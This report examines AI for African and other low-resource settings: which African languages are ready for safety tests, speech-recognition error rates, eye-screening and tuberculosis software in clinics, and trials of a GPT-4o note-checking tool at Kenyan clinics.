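Azime and colleagues wrote their 2026 report to decide which African languages could be included in future AI safety tests. They considered how much text each language has, how well models perform in it, how many people speak it, and whether it is spoken in a country with a national AI policy. They also asked native speakers and local technologists about their experience, and most had trouble finding online material in their own languages. Safeguards against harmful answers are generally less consistent in languages like these, which is one of the concerns behind *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025).

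The report sorts languages into four categories. Fifteen are "fully ready", including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten are "mostly ready", including Xhosa, Twi and Tswana. Another 33 are "emerging", including Wolof, Lingala, Tigrinya and Fon. The last category, "foundational support needed", contains every language missing from FLORES except Nigerian Pidgin. Since Africa has more than 2,000 languages, well over 1,900 are in this last category.

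"Fully ready" means that a language is ready to be included in a test, not that models work well in it. The categories don't follow accuracy closely either. GPT-4o averaged 41.6 in Twi and 56.4 in Luganda on the three tasks mentioned earlier, yet Twi is "mostly ready" and Luganda is "emerging". One reason may be that Ghana has a national AI policy and Uganda doesn't. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries have one, and a policy is weak evidence that a government will fund any particular language.

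The cut-off for the last category is also fairly arbitrary, because it depends on which languages one translation dataset, FLORES, happens to include. Still, languages outside FLORES usually lack tests. Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, which are widely used in northern Namibia, are two examples. In September 2026, *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* set out a plan to test translation software and language models in both, but the benchmark didn't exist yet. Until it does, a Namibian clinic that wants to know whether a chatbot understands patients who speak them will have to collect its own questions and ask its own staff to mark the answers.

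## How well does speech recognition work for African speakers?

The best speech recognisers now make about seven mistakes per hundred words in everyday Swahili. They make 25 or more in many other African languages, and the rate rises further when speakers mix in English.

These mistakes matter because many of the people charities hope to reach with chatbots would rather talk than type. The nonprofit Digital Green runs FarmerChat, an advice service for farmers. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large share of FarmerChat's questions arrive as voice recordings, because many users read little or find it hard to type in their own script. Some languages also have no widely agreed spelling, so someone who speaks one fluently and reads English well may never have written it. *The AI That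 Still Does Not Know How to Listen* (González Senosiain, 2026) reports that a speaker at a summit in Accra in September 2026 called language technology in Ghana "a voice problem" rather than a text problem.

A voice service usually uses one program to turn the caller's speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and another program to read the reply aloud. A language model that scores well on Yoruba exam questions is therefore little help to a caller if the first program garbles the question.

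### Counting the mistakes

Researchers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a mother says "my baby has a fever" and the recogniser writes "may be he is a fair view". It gets only "a" right, replaces the other four words, drops none and adds two, so the word error rate is (4 + 0 + 2) ÷ 5, or 120%. A rate above 100% means there are more errors than spoken words.

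Character error rate counts errors in letters and other characters instead of words. It is fairer when a transcript is readable but spells or divides words differently from the reference. In one five-word sentence in Bambara, the most widely spoken language in Mali, a recogniser wrote the word for "independence" as two words. That counts as one wrong word and one added word, so the word error rate was 40%, but the character error rate was only 2.8%. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a similar contrast for Yoruba, with a word error rate of 79% and a character error rate of 31%.

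Character error rate can also hide serious mistakes. In Yoruba, *oko* can mean farm, husband, vehicle or spear, depending on the marks for tone and vowel quality, so one missing mark can change the meaning. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both character and word error rates.

### AfriVox-v2

In *AfriVox-v2*, Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026) tested how well models recognise unscripted speech in 20 African languages. Most of the speech comes from two large collections, Africa Next Voices and Waxal, and another ten hours come from podcasts, interviews and other public recordings. The researchers compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash, three sizes of Meta's Omnilingual recogniser, and Sahara-v2, which their own company, Intron Health, trained with a focus on African speech. The table gives word error rates for some of the 14 languages in the main comparison.

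| Language | Sahara-v2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Omnilingual (largest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6% | 16.5% | 10.4% |
| Swahili | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Amharic | 25.3% | 24.9% | 32.7% |
| Hausa | 28.5% | 26.9% | 50.2% |
| Luganda | 39.3% | 31.5% | 42.2% |
| Fulani | 35.2% | 72.9% | 55.7% |
| Average of 14 | 23.8% | 32.1% | 32.2% |

Sahara-v2 had the lowest average error rate, but Gemini did better in Amharic, Hausa and Luganda, and all three systems were about equally good in Swahili. An imported system can therefore work as well as a regional one, at least in some languages.

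Intron's part in the test is a reason for some caution. It cleaned the recordings by finding clips on which its best model did unusually badly, listening to them and removing those with bad audio or mismatched transcripts. This probably helped Sahara a little, because faulty clips that only its rivals did badly on stayed in. On the other hand, Meta trained Omnilingual partly on Africa Next Voices, so that model may have had an advantage on similar recordings.

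The benchmark also sorts sentences into ten subjects, such as health, farming, finance and transport. Sahara's error rate was 16% for both health and farming, while Gemini's was 30% for health and 37% for farming. These results are rough because a language model assigned many of the subject labels, and when people checked a sample, only 42% of its labels were right. A separate score covers sentences that contain numbers, but it counts every word in them, so it doesn't show how often a recogniser gets a price or a dose wrong.

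### Bambara

Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026), in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, tested 37 recognisers on an hour of Bambara speech. Whisper large-v3, which anyone can download from OpenAI, had a word error rate of 121%. Whisper's training data didn't include Bambara. For one clip, one version of Whisper wrote a long row of sixes and two others wrote Arabic script.

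Meta's models, which had been trained on a small amount of Bambara, did much better. The best version of Meta's Omnilingual had a word error rate of 63%, and an older Meta system had 61%. The lowest rate, 47%, came from a model by RobotsMali, a Malian lab. Another RobotsMali model reached 48% with 114 million parameters, while Omnilingual has more than seven billion. The ranking fits the idea that training on the right language matters more than size, though some of the researchers who ran the comparison work for the organisations that built the leading systems.

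A word error rate of 47% is still far above the 15% that Diallo and colleagues consider acceptable for a voice assistant. Some of the errors are only misplaced word boundaries, since the best character error rate was 13%. The recording is of one man reading Mali's constitution aloud in a studio, so the sound is much clearer than a phone call from a market, but the legal vocabulary is harder than most callers would use.

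### Listed and usable

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov et al., 2025) describes Meta's system, released in November 2025, which covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of them new to speech recognition. The developers first trained it on about 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, so that it learned what speech in general sounds like. They then trained it on recordings with transcripts, some of them newly commissioned from native speakers.

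Across 81 languages that both models cover, the largest Omnilingual model had an average character error rate of 5.6%, compared with 22.6% for Whisper large-v3. Omnilingual did better in 65 of the languages.

To count as covered, a language needed an established writing system and some transcribed recordings, but there was no minimum accuracy. In one analysis, the character error rate was 10% or lower for 1,237 of 1,570 languages, but only 195 of the 546 languages with less than ten hours of training recordings got below 10%.

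A recogniser can meet Meta's threshold of a 10% character error rate and still get a third of the words wrong. Muchai and colleagues, who work at Microsoft's research lab in Nairobi, tested 52 recognisers on 39 African languages. The largest Omnilingual model had a median character error rate of 9% but a median word error rate of 34%. Whisper large-v3 did much worse, with a median word error rate of 98%.

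Many of Meta's scores also depend on an older collection of mostly religious readings in more than 1,000 languages. To see how much this matters, Keren and colleagues trained one version without the newly collected, more natural recordings, then tested it on those recordings in 13 languages it had trained on in other collections. Its character error rate was 39.5%, compared with 11.5% for a version also trained on the new recordings. Meta could have listed all 13 languages as covered by the first version, even though it would have been a poor choice for a helpline in any of them.

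Omnilingual also lets speakers add a language by supplying a few recordings with transcripts. In a test on 32 languages left out of the training data, the character error rate was 14% with ten examples, compared with 26% for the best version that used none. This is an easy way to start, but the error rate is probably still too high for medical advice.

### What causes the mistakes

Published error rates for Swahili range from about 3% to 43%. The 3.24% figure comes from recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud for Common Voice, a public collection, according to 林 (2026), in *肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識*, a Taiwanese news report on Kenyan voice services. The 43% comes from testing one recogniser on online videos and podcasts in which people switch between Swahili and English. Such tests differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say exactly how much each difference contributes.

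**Accent.** English is the easiest language in which to see the effect of accent, because recognisers have had so much practice with it. Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, another test from Intron, measured how well 19 recognisers handle English from more than ten African countries. These are the results for Whisper large-v3:

| Recordings in English | Word error rate |
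| --- | --- |
| Audiobooks, from a standard international test | 2% |
| African speakers reading sentences aloud | 26% |
| African speakers reading medical sentences aloud | 33% |
| African speakers in unscripted conversation | 13% |
| Nigerian doctors and patients in simulated consultations | 32% |
| African speakers reading sentences full of African names | 73% |

The audiobooks and the African sentences are both read speech, so spontaneous speech can't explain the jump from 2% to 26%. Accent probably explains much of it, though some of the sentences are medical. Intron's Sahara V2 scored about 12% on the same sentences and on the names. Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025), in *Afrispeech-Dialog*, also found that recognisers did over 10% worse on African-accented conversations than on native-accented speech.

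For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected 61 hours of speech in which people mix languages, mostly an African language with English. Across 12 languages, the best system, Intron's Sahara V2.5, had a word error rate of 36%, compared with 51% for Omnilingual and 55% for Gemini 3.6. The researchers told each system the main language of every clip, which a real service often couldn't do.

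Omnilingual had a word error rate of 85% in Luganda, which led the researchers to conclude that "coverage is not competence". In a Swahili clip about building work, it left out the English words "plaster work" all three times, though the transcript was still fluent Swahili. This barely raises the word error rate, because most of the other words are right, but a reader can no longer tell what the work is. Some errors are less serious. In Amharic, for example, a system is marked wrong for writing "Yale University" in Amharic letters when the reference uses Latin ones.

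Background noise seems to do less damage than other people's voices. Omnilingual's accuracy stayed fairly steady except on the noisiest 1% of recordings. In Digital Green's recordings from India, about one clip in five has more than one speaker, often because a relative or an adviser is helping the farmer with the app. Singh and colleagues built a system that picks out the farmer's voice before transcribing it, which cut the word error rate on such clips by 32% to 42% for three commercial recognisers. Many recognisers also output words when nobody is speaking.

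**Unscripted speech.** Test results are mixed on whether recognisers make more errors on unscripted speech than on reading aloud, though one would expect them to, because people hesitate and restart when they talk freely. In AfriVox-v2, Sahara's average error rate was 20.6% on an older set of mostly read recordings and 23.8% on the unscripted ones. Gemini did better on the unscripted set, and in the English table Whisper did better on conversation than on reading. The sets differ in vocabulary and sound quality, and some recognisers may have trained on similar recordings, so these tests can't isolate the effect of reading aloud.

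Recognisers often replace an unfamiliar word with a more common one that sounds like it. In Digital Green's Hindi recordings, "fertiliser" became "food" 194 times and "seed" became "in-between" 153 times. One recogniser had the lowest word error rate in an earlier Hindi test but came fifth when farming words counted for more. A farm service that relies on word error rate alone could therefore choose the wrong recogniser.

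Further training on local recordings can address several of these problems at once. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) tried this for spontaneous speech in 19 African languages.

### From one wrong word to a wrong answer

The most common of these mix-ups in Digital Green's Hindi recordings, with 335 cases, was *davā* (medicine or pesticide) transcribed as *dāvā* (claim). A farmer's question, "Which medicine for wheat?", could become "Which claim for wheat?" FarmerChat's current system passes the transcript to the language model as though the farmer had typed it. The recognition company may reject a clip for its length or noise, but nothing checks whether the words make sense. The language model could reasonably respond by explaining how to file a crop insurance claim instead of how to treat the wheat.

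The model might understand a longer question despite the same mistake. If the farmer had asked, "Which medicine should I spray on my wheat?", the word "spray" would probably let the model guess what "claim" meant. One wrong word in eight is an error rate of 12.5%, which is good for most African languages, but whether the answer is useful depends on which word is wrong.

Singh and colleagues used a language model to judge how often one commercial recogniser kept the farmer's meaning. In the quietest recordings, the recogniser kept it fully 83% of the time and lost it altogether 6% of the time. In the noisiest, the figures were 78% and 10%. The study didn't measure how many farmers then got bad advice. The farmers spoke Hindi, Telugu or Odia, so results may be worse for African languages with higher error rates.

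Digital Green has designed a check to stop bad transcripts before they reach the language model, but hasn't yet measured how well it works. MsingiAI, a Kenyan company, tested a voice service with farmers for a week and ran into background noise and invented content. It has since worked on getting the system to ask callers about anything it didn't catch. The farmers could call from ordinary phones without an internet connection, but they paid for the airtime, so repeated questions cost them money. It may be better to confirm only the words that would change the advice, such as the crop, the chemical and the dose.

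## Why did accurate medical imaging AI struggle in clinics?

Chatbots and speech recognisers make many mistakes in African languages, so when a helpline fails it is hard to separate the model's errors from the clinic's problems. The two are easier to separate with medical images, because the patient's language doesn't affect a photograph of an eye, and by the late 2010s software could read such photographs about as accurately as specialists. Nurses in Thai clinics still had a lot of trouble with Google's eye-screening software.

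### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but treatment greatly reduces the risk if a doctor finds the damage in time. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. The country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

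Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, often several weeks' worth at a time. The reply typically took one or two more weeks, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor et al., 2020). Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal eye but couldn't judge how serious the damage was. Google's software was supposed to give a result in under ten minutes.

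There was good reason to expect the model to work. Google had trained it on more than 130,000 photographs from an American collection and Indian hospitals. In a test on stored photographs of 7,517 Thai patients, it caught 96.9% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy and correctly cleared 95.6% of the rest, according to a comparison of studies in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). But the test excluded photographs that were too unclear to grade.

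Google then put the software into 11 clinics, and Beede's team spent several months observing and interviewing the nurses who used it. The developers had designed it to reject any photograph below a certain quality so that its readings would be accurate. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and they were especially frustrated when they thought the eye was healthy.

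Clinics also had to upload each photograph to Google's servers, and several had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but the clinic screened only ten in the first two hours. But Beede also described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the new tool.

The formal accuracy study came out two years later. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. Thai retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, and a panel of American specialists supplied the reference answers. These are the results for sight-threatening disease:

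| | Software | Thai specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The software missed fewer cases than the specialists did and raised about as many false alarms. These results can't be explained by Google fixing the problems after the field study appeared in April 2020, because the clinics saw all 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Beede and colleagues did their interviews alongside a study of the software's accuracy, probably this one.

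The two findings are consistent because an accuracy score covers only the answers the software gives. If a clinic photographs 100 patients, and the software rejects 21 of the photos and reads the other 79 with 95% accuracy, only 75 patients get a correct answer. Four get a wrong answer and 21 get none.

Sending those 21 people to a specialist is the safe choice, because a blurred picture can hide disease, but it burdens patients with a specialist visit because of a bad photograph. In the Thai study, 31.5% of patients received a referral, including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as people with retinopathy.

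*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the study, calls the software's wider benefits "implied but unproven". The study didn't measure whether more patients went to their follow-up appointments or whether the software saved specialists' time. Yuan and Lee also point out that better screening helps little without specialists to treat the people it finds.

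### Rating the Thai case

Heeks's seven dimensions describe the Thai problems reasonably well. The scores below are rough judgements, made with the benefit of hindsight.

| Dimension | What the design needed, and what the clinics had | Gap (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | It needed sharp photographs, and over a fifth fell short | 7 |
| Technology | It needed a fast connection, and several clinics had a slow one | 6 |
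| Processes | It was meant to give a result on the spot, but a rejected image meant another trip | 6 |
| Objectives and values | The ministry, nurses and patients all wanted quicker screening | 1 |
| Staffing and skills | Nurses already took the photographs, but not always to the software's standard | 3 |
| Management systems and structures | It fitted into the existing national programme | 2 |
| Other resources | It needed well-arranged rooms, and patients needed time and transport for second visits | 5 |

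The total is 30 out of 70, in the same band as the invented maternity chatbot's first score. Most of the trouble comes from taking the photograph, sending it, and deciding what to do with a bad one, all of which a clinic can act on. After the field study, Google's team and local staff considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and changing the model to handle imperfect images better.

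Values scored low for a reason an accuracy study would not show. Several nurses told Beede's team that doctors dismissed their readings, and the nurses hoped the software would prove them right.

### Bad photographs after 2020

The software was later used much more widely, mostly in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. By 2024 it had supported more than 600,000 screenings, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Google then licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand, which aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years. About one million of those are planned for Thailand, according to The Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025).

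Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, checked whether the software still worked after all this use. They randomly sampled 4,537 patients from 45 Indian sites, with one photograph each, and American ophthalmologists graded the photographs independently. For severe retinopathy, the software had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity. It underrated four severe cases but still rated them serious enough to refer, so every patient in the sample with severe retinopathy got a referral.

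The software still rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, about the same share as in Thailand, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the software rejected 32.5%, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that don't open wide. In this sample, 947 photographs were ungradable and 674 showed moderate or worse retinopathy. Going by these photographs alone, poor image quality would send more people to a specialist than retinopathy would. The Indian sites reduce this harm by taking up to three photographs of each eye and, if all of them are unusable, widening the pupil with drops and trying again.

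The developers chose this strictness deliberately, and Brant and colleagues say each institution could in principle adjust it. A looser setting has its own risks. For example, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial tools in northern India on photographs of 250 people with diabetes. Their specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. One tool reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes, while a human grader found it in 27%.

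The researchers installed the best of the three in a community health centre in Punjab. They knew from earlier work that light was a problem, so they sealed the windows of a room and sat each patient in the dark for at least two minutes to let the pupils widen. An optometrist took the photographs. Agreement between the software and the human graders on image quality rose from none in February to fairly good in June, as the optometrist gained practice.

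This tool accepted 99.5% of the images at the centre in Punjab, a much higher share than Google's did. However, it graded nearly all of the 7.3% of eyes that human graders considered ungradable, many of them because of cataracts. In Thailand, Google's software instead rejected some photographs a person could have read, but nurses could at least see when that happened.

Slow internet has been easier to work around. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Onyeze, Sartawi and Nayyer, 2025) reviews six studies from poorer countries, including a 2020 test in India of software that runs offline with a smartphone-based camera. The software had 93% sensitivity and 92.5% specificity in 900 people. A clinic using a tool like this wouldn't need to upload anything before giving a result, but it would still need good photographs.

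### Getting patients to the eye clinic

A referral helps only if the patient acts on it. In Punjab, Duggal and colleagues referred 64 people and tried to phone them a month later. They reached 28. Nine of those had gone for a follow-up visit, but five of the nine had gone to places with no eye care. Eleven people said they had been too busy with the harvest.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake* (Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Rwanda that tested whether a faster result would help. Researchers screened 827 people with diabetes, and the software flagged 275 for referral. A random half of those 275 received the software's result immediately, while the other half waited three to five days for a human grader's result.

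In the immediate group, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the group that waited. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of work on diabetic retinopathy, adds that the immediate group went sooner. The 11.9-percentage-point difference is barely statistically significant (P = 0.048). With about 137 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 24 points.

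The gain probably comes from giving patients their results sooner. A patient who gets the result in the clinic can ask what it means, and staff can explain where to go and why it matters. A patient who gets it days later has gone back to work and may be hard to reach, as in Punjab. If so, an on-site specialist would do just as well, but Rwanda's clinics don't have one, so they need the software to give results that quickly. The benefit may be larger than the trial found in places like Thailand, where the usual wait was weeks.

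*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combines six studies and estimates that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend referral appointments after AI-assisted screening (plausible range 1.18 to 3.03). Results varied so much between studies that the average isn't a good guide to any one clinic. The effect was largest where health services had also switched from routine to targeted referrals. Four of the six services used the immediate result to encourage patients to seek care. Buying the software without changing anything else would probably achieve less.

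These results don't show that patients kept their sight. The Rwandan trial also counted everyone the software flagged, including anyone flagged by mistake who made an unnecessary trip. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes the design of a larger trial, which was to avoid this problem by counting only people who needed the referral. The plan was to enrol 2,364 people and compare an immediate result and counselling with a phone call, typically two to four weeks later.

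### Tuberculosis software and its cut-offs

Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays is probably the best example of imported medical AI that health services have adopted. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few people who can read an X-ray, and Tanzania, with 60 radiologists, is typical. In its guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) said that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, for mass screening and for deciding which patients need further tests.

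WHO made this a conditional recommendation and rated the evidence as low certainty. It had evaluations of only three products. Because these covered different populations and settings, WHO couldn't combine them into a single estimate of accuracy and reported ranges instead (*Summary of the evidence and rationale*). Many more products have since come on the market, and WHO approved six in June 2025 after inviting manufacturers to submit their software for assessment (WHO, 2025).

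The software gives each X-ray a score, for example from 0 to 100. WHO's approval doesn't set a universal cut-off, so each programme decides which score is high enough to send someone for a sputum test, which looks for the bacteria. Suppose a van X-rays 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis. A cut-off of 30 might flag 250 people, including 19 of the 20, while a cut-off of 60 might flag 100, including 16. A district that can run 250 sputum tests should choose 30 and find three more patients. If it can run only 100, the lower cut-off would create a queue, and some people with tuberculosis might leave before being tested.

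Local conditions also change what a score means. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, notes that old tuberculosis or chronic lung disease can raise the scores of people who don't currently have tuberculosis. In older people and people with HIV, tuberculosis may look unusual on an X-ray, so the software can miss it. The type of X-ray machine also affects scores. A cut-off that works in a young city with little HIV could therefore fail in a mining district full of former patients, even if tuberculosis were equally common in both. *Beyond overall accuracy* reports that accuracy at any fixed cut-off has varied between countries, even for products that do well on average.

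To set its own cut-off, a programme decides what share of cases it wants to catch, X-rays a sample of local people, tests their sputum, and finds the score that catches that share. It has to test people whose X-rays look normal or only slightly abnormal too, or it won't know how many cases the software missed. Many studies have skipped this step for people without symptoms, according to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, so there is little evidence on where their cut-off should be. This testing is also expensive, because most results are negative. A poor district may need a cheaper version, like the "pragmatic" calibration that researchers studied in Tondo, a district of Manila, in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*.

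Tuberculosis software is still built on assumptions from elsewhere, but its users can make one of the most important choices themselves, as WHO tells them to. Google's developers had already decided how clear a photograph had to be by the time their software reached the Thai nurses.

### Accuracy away from home

Poor image quality is easy to notice in an eye clinic because the software rejects the picture. Differences between slides can be much harder to see in cervical screening, where laboratories look for abnormal cells on slides that they prepare, stain and scan in different ways. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026) mentions that even the acidity of the local tap water can change the colours. It also cites a commercial product whose manufacturer claimed a specificity of at least 63.5%, while an independent test found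 12%. At 12%, the product would give 880 false alarms for every 1,000 women without the condition, instead of at most 365.

Sultana and colleagues take this example from an earlier review, which attributed the drop partly to differences in slide preparation, scanner and staining. Any two laboratories can differ in these ways, so the example isn't evidence about poorer countries in particular. But poorer countries may be more exposed, because many still smear cells directly onto the slide, which is cheap, while laboratories with more money have largely moved to a liquid-based method that gives a cleaner image. Even switching between two brands of the liquid-based method can lower accuracy, and models that were over 90% accurate on slides from one brand fell to as little as 60% on slides from the other.

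A hospital would struggle to spot such a mismatch before buying. Sultana and colleagues examined 28 collections of cervical images that researchers use to build or test AI, and only 7% had a proper description of the staining procedure. More than half didn't record the scanning mode, which determines how much of a thick clump of cells is in focus. This could be a large information gap on Heeks's scale, but nobody can rate it.

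Chen, Li and Lin (2026) looked for the same pattern across medicine in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*. They collected 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, of AI that had already reached clinical use, and compared its accuracy with that of human practitioners on the same cases.

| Where the AI was used | AI | Practitioners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% |
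| The country or city where it was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% |

The AI did better than practitioners where it was developed but lost that advantage elsewhere. This fits the Vietnamese results for COVID-19 models, but the comparison is rough. Studies done elsewhere may involve harder diseases, and "elsewhere" can mean another city in the same country, so the third row doesn't only reflect differences between rich and poor countries.

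The evidence in the last row is even weaker, because only about eight of the 164 groups of patients with a known location came from lower-middle-income countries and none came from low-income ones. The difference of 5.5 points in favour of practitioners could easily be chance (P = 0.48), so it can't show whether AI is worse than doctors in poorer countries or just as good. The studies also stop in January 2024 and mostly cover specialised software, so they provide little evidence about language models for clinicians.

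The eye-screening software used in Thailand is a counterexample, since it missed fewer cases than the local specialists. Chen and colleagues argue that where competent practitioners are scarce, even software that only matches them can be valuable. They also warn that practitioners in poorly funded hospitals may be tired and badly equipped, so matching them might not be good enough. For a clinic with nobody to read its images, the relevant comparison is instead with a reading that arrives weeks late or never.

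## Do language models improve care in African clinics?

Language models have improved clinicians' notes in the African clinics where researchers have tested them, but nobody has yet shown that patients recover better as a result. The closest evidence comes from four studies, three at one chain of clinics in Kenya and one in northern Nigeria. In all four, the model commented on a health worker's notes about a patient, and the health worker decided what to do.

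### Fitting the tool to the consultation

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship instead of a doctor's degree. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. A clinician could click a button to send the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and get advice.

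*A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Overconfidence may be partly why it wasn't higher, because a clinician who feels sure of a diagnosis doesn't ask for a second opinion. Some of the visits where clinicians don't ask are presumably the ones where advice would help most.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaced the button in January 2025. The model reads the notes automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up means a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can still disagree with.

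Penda made many small changes before the tool worked. At first the model commented only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change it. Early versions had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning appeared. Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history came up so often that Penda relaxed the threshold. The tool also became slow when dozens of clinicians used it at once, so engineers reworked it to respond in under three seconds.

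Penda's staff adapted the model without retraining it. They wrote a long prompt with Kenyan treatment guidelines, the clinics' own rules and examples of red, yellow and green cases. In Heeks's terms this was local improvisation, and it mostly narrowed the gap in processes.

### What coaching added

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The model also ran on the other half's notes without showing them its warnings, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received. Managers tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. At the start it was 35 to 40% in both groups, so the warnings were making little difference.

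In March Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. A colleague in each clinic explained the tool to the others and coached them. Managers showed clinicians how their share of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's, and praised those who used the tool well. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda asked them to write them during the visit. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

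To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rate was lower in the group with the tool, and the table shows by how much.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
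| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment could easily be due to chance. Coaching probably explains part of the improvement, but the tool also became faster during the first month, Penda was still editing the prompt, and clinicians were getting used to the tool. Still, a clinic that installed the same software and did nothing more should expect results closer to those in the first column.

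### Fewer errors on paper

The published figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. For diagnostic errors, the shares were about 35% and 29%. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that these high error rates and the unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

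When two physicians rated the same note, they often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement adds noise to both groups, so it can't explain the gap between them. The length of the notes might explain some of it. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote 600 characters per visit and the others 490, and reviewers would find fewer omissions in a longer note even if the patient received the same care.

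The measured benefit was even larger when OpenAI's own models rated the notes, with treatment errors down by 19 to 22%. Korom and colleagues point out that a language model had also commented on those notes as clinicians wrote them, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model rates highly. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, though only about 39% answered. Among those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' reports are an imperfect guide to good care. Patients whom Penda's clinicians had given inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere (8% compared with 12%), probably because they had got the medicine they wanted.

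### A randomised trial with two answers

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomized trial at all 16 Penda clinics, run between April and July 2025. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which group a patient was in, decided whether the treatment had failed, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

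Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The plausible range for that ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, where 1 means no difference.

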